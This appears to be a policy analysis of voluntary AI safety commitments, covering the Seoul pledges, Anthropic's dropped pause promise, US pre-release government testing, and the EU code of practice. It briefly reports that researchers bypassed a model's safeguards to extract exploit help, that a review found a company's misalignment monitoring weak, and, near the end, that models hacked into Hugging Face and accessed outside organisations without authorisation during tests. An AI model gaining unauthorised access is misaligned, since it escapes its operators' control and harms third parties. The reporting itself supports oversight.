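Governments could learn very little about these companies from whether they had signed. Signatories received both the highest and lowest scores, and Alibaba, which didn't sign, scored higher than two companies that did. Whether a company published a framework is a better guide to its score, except in xAI's case, but this is partly circular because the quality of the framework is one of the six areas the experts graded. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told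 Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

It can be hard to tell whether a company even has a framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published. The 2026 index says that Z.ai has none, which agrees with METR's list.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

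The signatories also promised to "publicly report" what their models can do and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, help assess the risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking these promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and said that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". According to TIME, the company took 22 days to publish a model card, the document in which it normally describes its safety tests, and the card's safety section was brief. Google published a fuller version on 28 April, in which it reported that the model had become significantly, though not yet dangerously, better at tasks such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

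In their letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, the parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its testers and say when they had access.

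Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model "as part of our development process". It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. In April, a Google executive had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", although the company had already offered the model to all free users.

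The text gives no date for safety reports and doesn't define deployment, so whether Google broke its commitment depends on how one reads it. On a literal reading, a late report still meets the commitment. But a report published after a release comes too late for the public and the government to use it to object, so Google's reading defeats much of the purpose. The letter did achieve something, since Google had previously not answered when a journalist asked whether it had shared the model with governments.

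TIME's account contains no response from the British government. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Under the previous government, Computer Weekly had asked Kyle's department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

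The complaint also concerned a company that was far from the worst offender. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 and by late August had published no safety report on it. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If critics choose the nearest company as their target, the others have little reason to do better.

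### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made a similar promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with a list of measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these measures, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

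Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It will follow the stricter measures if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

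In a post accompanying the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons.

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
- Governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped.
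- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let outside experts review it.

These reasons are plausible, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and no guarantee that governments would act. The old policy changed the company's behaviour at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons at what it calls "reasonable costs". It dropped the promise to pause when it expected the next steps to cost far more, and a government would most like to know how a company behaves when safety becomes expensive.

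The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. Anthropic can cite the clause that lets its approach evolve, and it published its reasons as that clause requires, but a government that relied on the promise would still not get a pause.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that three other signatories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had noticed that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. One of the institute's reviewers nevertheless blamed Anthropic for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because its framework had been the model for many others.

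The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that breaking them openly was better than breaking them silently later.

In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The institute's index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier, but with a grade of C+, so the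 two judgements are compatible.

### When pledges work in a race

Anthropic's argument about competitors describes a race in which a company loses if it alone is careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model of such a race to examine when pledges help. Two teams compete for a large prize over many rounds. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs money, or cut corners, which is free and faster. But a team that wins by cutting corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

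In the researchers' main example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes about 100 rounds, and cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 60%, their formulas give a team these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team cuts corners | 61 | 31 |

When the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each team earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. At lower risks the teams earn more if both cut corners, and at higher risks safe work prevails without intervention.

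Han and colleagues then let the teams pledge to work safely. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread among 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing best.

In the lower part of the range where the conflict exists, the most successful strategy was to pledge, work safely with other teams that pledged, punish those that broke their pledge, and cut corners against teams that hadn't pledged. A team that refuses to pledge can't take advantage of a rival using this strategy, because both cut corners and earn 31. Two teams that keep their pledges earn 51, less the small cost of pledging. At low risks, teams that openly refused to pledge did best. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishing every team that cuts corners,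 which would discourage risks worth taking.

The result depends on how much the punishment slows each team. Suppose it slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest team only from 1 to 0.7, the honest team still wins the race. If punishing slows the honest team by 1 as well, it stops and the cheat wins. Under those conditions, Han and colleagues found that some teams kept pledging and cheating.

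The Seoul commitments include no agreed punishment for breaking them. The model also assumes that teams can tell when a rival has cut corners, but Anthropic could not always tell whether its own models had crossed its thresholds. In the model, a pledge binds a team only if its rival has pledged too, while the Seoul promise applied to every signatory whatever DeepSeek or any other non-signatory did.

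Anthropic's new policy is closer to the model's conditional pledges than the Seoul text is, because the company will follow its stricter measures only if its rivals do. But those pledges lead to safety in the model because breaking one brings a penalty. Without a penalty, each company can wait for the others to go first, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers worry that this encourages a race to the bottom.

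The model also leaves out harm to the public. In the model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the team that caused it, whereas the Seoul commitments concern severe risks to everyone else. Including that harm would make safe work better for society even at some disaster risks below 33%.

### A training delay and a critical review

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, but it continued smaller-scale research.

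Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. By that estimate the delay is a very small safety measure, but it can still be an informative signal. In Spence's model, education signals productivity even though it teaches workers nothing useful, because it is harder for less productive workers to obtain. Similarly, a six-week delay is informative if it would hurt a careless company more than a careful one. It probably would, because a company that cared nothing for safety would lose the same six weeks and get nothing it valued in return. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic cares about safety.

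It is difficult to say how much evidence the training delay provides. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company would have been ready to start training in November. Holding back new models probably costs more than delaying training, since it means giving up sales, and customers can see whether a new model has appeared. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, whereas under the old policy a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, but it came 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the company may also have wanted to answer its critics.

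Anthropic had taken a different risk in October, when METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

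Accepting a review like this probably costs less money than the delay but is a better signal, because a company with worse monitoring would expect a worse report. Anthropic also had good reason to expect criticism, since in March 2026 a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still gave METR access again.

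However, Anthropic appoints its own reviewers, and its policy requires outside review only in some circumstances. A company with more to hide could choose a more lenient reviewer or share less information with them.

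## Agreements to let governments test models before release

In principle, a company that lets government testers examine an unreleased model should send a better signal than one that makes a pledge or arranges its own review, because it can't choose its government the way it can choose other reviewers.

### What a company hands over

A company mainly hands over its model, before customers or competitors have seen it. US testers often get a version with weakened safeguards. NIST also says that evaluators from across the government may take part, that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that testing can continue after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

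Companies also give up staff time. When CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

Staff time costs a careful company about as much as a careless one, so a government learns little from a company's willingness to spend it. The risk of an unwelcome finding distinguishes them better because it is higher for the careless company. Suppose testers have a 10% chance of finding something serious in a careful company's model and a 60% chance in a careless company's, and that a serious finding costs either company 20. Agreeing to a test then costs the careful company 2 on average and the careless one 12. If companies that agree receive lenient treatment worth 5, only the careful company will agree.

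Now suppose the government keeps its findings private, so that a bad finding costs a company only 5. The average costs fall to 0.5 and 3, and both companies agree. Officials can no longer tell the companies apart by who agreed, but they have the test results, so they need to guess less.

### Who joined, and when

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test new models before release, and Britain set up an institute to do it. By April 2024, the press was reporting that most of the companies had not given the institute that access. Google itself said that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after its release.

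Access had improved by June 2026, at least at Anthropic. In the weeks before the company released Claude Fable 5, the British institute, the US government and several private groups helped Anthropic's staff attack the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The US government announced its first agreements to test models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and the Trump administration later renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Meta and Amazon were not among the five, and it is unclear whether CAISI asked them.

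The three companies that signed later had less reason to think they could avoid testing. A week before their agreements, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for new AI rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. A company that expects the government to ask for its models anyway gives up little by offering them, so an agreement signed in 2024 is probably better evidence of willingness to be tested than one signed in 2026.

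### The order of 2 June 2026

In April, Anthropic alarmed officials with Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company called it too dangerous for public release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired a first draft of the order, which Trump backed away from. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

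The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
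2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer for it. The benchmark covers only hacking, although many of the companies' earlier promises also concerned biological weapons and loss of control. The NSA decides which models are covered, but the companies' testing agreements are with CAISI, and the order only requires the other departments to consult CAISI's parent department.

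The order does not let the government block a release. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that cooperates can't insist on a prompt answer or a favour in return.

### Two launches in the summer of 2026

Within weeks, the administration had restricted new models from both of the companies that had been sharing them since 2024.

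On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few organisations to help them defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version. It more often uses these controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

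The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the discovery was minor because every weaker model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published neither its order nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders had only the company's account of the evidence.

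Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

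| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreement | August 2024 | August 2024 |
| Government tests before general release | Yes | Yes |
| What the government did | Issued an export-control order three days after release | Asked for a limited release beforehand |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | 20 partners at first |
| General access | Restored on 1 July, after 19 days | 9 July, about two weeks after the request |

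Neither company's history of cooperation made its launch smoother. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, which suggests that officials were responding to what the models could do rather than to how willing their makers were to cooperate.

It is harder to explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request. The simplest explanation is timing, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Department of Defense, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government had singled the company out.

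The testers' opinion may have had little influence on the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the Amazon report and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, their view did not prevent the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review.

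### The framework and its secrecy

The White House finished its testing framework by the deadline of 1 August. On 4 August it went through the framework with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and told them it would not publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in early September, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for its release by then.

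Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and a log of everyone who does. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, they could be expensive, because AI companies use their newest models in their own work.

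Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. The exemption is an odd gap in a security programme because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The administration was soon considering whether to include open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the framework involves national security and will keep changing. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, answered that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Chilson is right to separate the two. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid being covered, but knowing the deadlines or the confidentiality rules wouldn't help it do that.

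Secrecy removes most of the signal's value to the public. When a company announces that it takes part, its customers can't tell whether it has accepted a month of hard scrutiny or very little. They learn even less when a company stays out, because it may not have been invited or may not have known enough about the review to volunteer. The White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings, and Semafor reported industry concerns that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

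A secret agreement can still work as a signal to officials, since they know the terms and which companies have accepted them. Secrecy may also encourage companies to show testers their worst problems. But as in the earlier example, a company with serious problems loses less by agreeing if only the testers and officials will hear about them.

Test results have also become harder to find. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News. The public now depends largely on companies to report the testers' views, and companies are much more likely to quote praise, such as "extraordinarily strong", than criticism.

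### What the participants gained

The best-supported benefit for companies is influence over the rules. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the US government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models. Anthropic also offered to contribute tests and tools that the government could use on the whole industry.

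Nvidia may also have influenced the framework, which exempted open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours such models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that he met Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the week before the August briefings, and that the company's staff attended the briefings. Huang may not have caused the exemption, since the administration had other reasons to favour open models and the framework was already complete by the time of the briefings.

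Participants may also learn classified information about their own models, because the order lets officials share benchmark results with developers "as appropriate". Outsiders can't tell how much information developers have received.

The order directs officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and others get access to covered models where appropriate, which could bring the models' makers some business, though it promises no contracts. In May, the White House's cyber office was developing a plan that would have linked testing more closely to government business, by requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Under such a rule, a company that refused testing could lose all its government customers.

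Participating did not speed up releases that summer. According to The Information, Altman told OpenAI's staff that a limited preview was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, so he evidently expected that refusing would delay the wide release further. OpenAI was worse off than developers of open models, because the framework contained no requests for them. In its launch post, OpenAI complained that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" (OpenAI).

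### Whether a company could refuse

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". The White House denies this. When reporters wrote that it had approved GPT-5.6 for release, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

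The official was right that the order compels nobody. But the Commerce Department has separate power over exports, and Anthropic's experience showed that the department could use that power to take a model off the market within hours. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had, in Axios' words, "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with a process in which nobody grants approval.

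For the few companies with the most capable closed models, then, the scheme is voluntary mainly in name. It is more plausibly voluntary for everyone else, since companies with less advanced systems appear likely to fall outside it. However, no leading developer is known to have refused a test and released its model anyway, so nobody can say how the administration would respond. Some of Trump's allies would probably oppose a harsh response. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had publicly warned against restricting access to the best American models.

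The terms on which Anthropic got its models back come closest to showing what a company gives a government in return for lifting controls. According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's promises, including one to look for and deal with security problems proactively. Anthropic's announcement that day listed earlier access for government testers to its models and their safeguards, company staff to work alongside them, and a "significant" share of its computing power for government testing and research.

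Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic had been doing for almost two years, and even while objecting to the order, the company had said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. Anthropic may well have been willing to make all of the promises without pressure. But a company whose best products are off the market has a strong reason to make such promises whether or not it wants to cooperate, so they are better evidence of the government's leverage than of Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

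### The testers' independence

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director.

The White House was also becoming more involved. Around April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior members of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

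In its November story for ABC News, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because even an independent technical opinion is of little use if nobody consults it before an order like the one of 12 June.

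But the two offices that Kratsios and Cairncross lead asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the testers report to them, a company that shares a model is giving evidence directly to people who may try to delay its launch. That makes an unwelcome finding more damaging to the company, which would normally strengthen the signal it sends by sharing the model. But it also exposes companies to political risk unrelated to safety. A careful company might hesitate to share a model because it is on bad terms with the White House. A careless company with friends there would have little to fear, and officials could mistake its political connections for a willingness to cooperate.

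## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

American companies that let the government test their models had no enforceable claim to anything in return. The European Commission has set out in written guidance how the AI Office will treat companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI and those that don't.

### How the code relates to the law

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the model's training data, whether or not the company has signed the code. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes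 that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The code describes one way to meet these duties. Under Article 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a company with a systemic-risk model may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is an official European technical standard, and the law presumes that a company following one meets the duties it covers. Article 55 attaches no such presumption to a code, and the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law.

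The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps companies write the copyright policy that the Act requires. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Those companies write a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and send it to the AI Office along with reports on their models.

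Some requirements in the safety chapter are easier to check than others. Its eighth commitment, for example, concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An official can see whether a company has filled the four roles, but would find it much harder to judge whether its culture is healthy. The Commission published this guidance, with a detailed checklist, 15 months after the code because it thought the wording on responsibilities needed clarifying.

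### Did companies weaken the draft?

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting from July 2024. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The code went through three drafts and missed its expected date of May 2025, as Paul, Weiss notes. It appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the companies' legal duties began.

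Critics have accused companies of using this process to weaken the code. One change that fits this accusation is the removal of key performance indicators, which leaves outsiders with fewer measurable signs of whether a company is doing what it promised. The third draft left the indicators out and strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and the drafters told readers not to expect indicators in the final version (Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

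The draft does not show who asked for the change. Companies had an obvious interest in it, but the experts may also have doubted that anyone could choose good indicators for such a young field. In its public account of the drafting, the Commission emphasises that the experts were independent and that academics, civil society groups and copyright holders took part as well as industry. This only partly answers the complaint, because we still don't know whose advice the experts followed. Even if companies did weaken the code, Meta declined to sign it.

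### What signatories get

The table draws on the Act and the European Commission's guidance, including *Article 101*, which sets out the rules on fines, and the *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| | Signatories | Companies that have not signed |
|---|---|---|
| How they show compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which the Commission assesses |
| What they explain | How they carry out the code | What they do instead and why it satisfies the Act, for example by comparing it with the code point by point |
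| What the AI Office monitors | Mainly whether they follow the code | Their own measures, possibly with more requests for information and model access |
| Incomplete measures before August 2026 | The AI Office assumed good faith | No such assurance |
| Fines | The Commission must take their code commitments into account | They have no code commitments to take into account |

The Commission also says that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about what they do. A company gets these advantages only for the chapters it signs. Signatories can also join a taskforce on how to apply the code, which the AI Office chairs. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

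The assumption of good faith had limited value because the AI Office had no power to fine anyone during that year, though Bristows, a law firm, described it as an informal grace period. Signatories mainly gained help in complying and in releasing new models without delay.

The provision on fines could be worth far more. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. If the Commission reduced that fine by a tenth because the company had signed the code, the company would save €150 million. A careful company with a 2% chance of such a fine would value the discount at €3 million, while a careless one with a 20% chance would value it at €30 million. The discount would therefore appeal most to the companies the Commission has most reason to worry about.

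The Act doesn't guarantee signatories smaller fines, although Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny. Article 101 requires the Commission to take the commitments into account when setting fines, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. The Commission might be lenient with a signatory that tried to follow the code and made a mistake, but it could just as reasonably be stricter with one that signed the code and ignored it.

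### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's public list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, so the shorter list doesn't prove that any company withdrew, or that the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are not on it, have refused to sign.

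Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. It seems to object to disclosing information about its models or to the copyright measures, rather than to safety work, since it accepted the chapter with the most safety work. But its signature is weak evidence that it is careful, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked its safety practices below those of Alibaba, which is not listed as a signatory.

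Signing the code added little burden for a company that already meant to obey the Act. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies "signal their intent" to follow the code by signing it. Since signatories may withdraw at any time, a company could have signed in August 2025 to gain goodwill and left a year later, just before the AI Office could fine it. None of the large developers that signed appears to have done this, which is slightly better evidence of their intentions than their signatures.

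### Why Meta refused

Meta's stated reasons were that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission disputes the second point, saying the code serves as guidance and adds no obligations to those already in the law.

There are at least three ways to read the refusal: as unwillingness to cooperate, as a genuine legal objection, or as bargaining.

Refusing to sign the code was a poor way for Meta to avoid regulation, because the Act binds the company anyway. Meta instead had to justify its own measures and risked more questions from the AI Office. An uncooperative company would have reason to refuse only if it expected weak enforcement, or expected the AI Office to accept measures less strict than the code's. Meta had also signed the White House and Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, although those promises were easier to make and it later weakened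 its commitment to pause.

The legal objection is plausible. A company that thinks the Act requires less than the code does would rather defend its own reading than adopt the Commission's. However, several other large companies with ample legal staff signed. Meta could also have signed only the chapters it accepted, as xAI did, so an objection to copyright rules alone can't explain why it rejected the safety chapter.

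Bargaining is harder to rule out as a motive for Meta's refusal to sign. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission wanted existing developers to sign before August 2025, and the US administration was accusing it of forcing American companies to do so. Meta's public refusal added to the pressure on the Commission. But if Meta was holding out for better terms, it has gained little. The Commission confirmed the code as an official way to show compliance two weeks after Meta's refusal, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule.

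The legal explanation fits the public facts best, but it isn't entirely separate from the other two. A company may sincerely believe that a code goes too far partly because it would like to do less than the code requires. Meta's refusal is evidence that it did not want to be held to the Commission's reading of the Act, but much weaker evidence that it does not intend to obey the Act. The compliance report that Meta has to send the AI Office as a non-signatory would be better evidence, but companies submit these documents through a confidential system.

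### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change this date. Companies have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models they put on the market before August 2025.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss safety practices with the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

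The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. In Mätzler's view, the requests showed that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or met the standards of its three chapters in another way.

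Two days later Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* published an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission had sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about safety, asking how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers had not received these questions because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them.

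More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests.

This is the best public evidence that the Commission treats companies differently, and in both cases it did so based on their conduct. Companies that had already talked to the Commission about safety could avoid the formal questions, while those that had ignored it on copyright received them. Virkkunen did not mention signatures. Signing may still have helped indirectly, because the AI Office promised its support "especially" to signatories, so they probably had more of these conversations.

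The Commission did not name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so outsiders can't compare how often signatories and other companies received requests. The public list of signatories has 22 names, counting xAI, so at least nine of the recipients were not on it. The figures don't show whether the others were.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, became known in October as two recipients of the AI Office's requests for information. In July, OpenAI had admitted that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, during a security test, and Anthropic had said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the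 AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it emerged in November that the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since.

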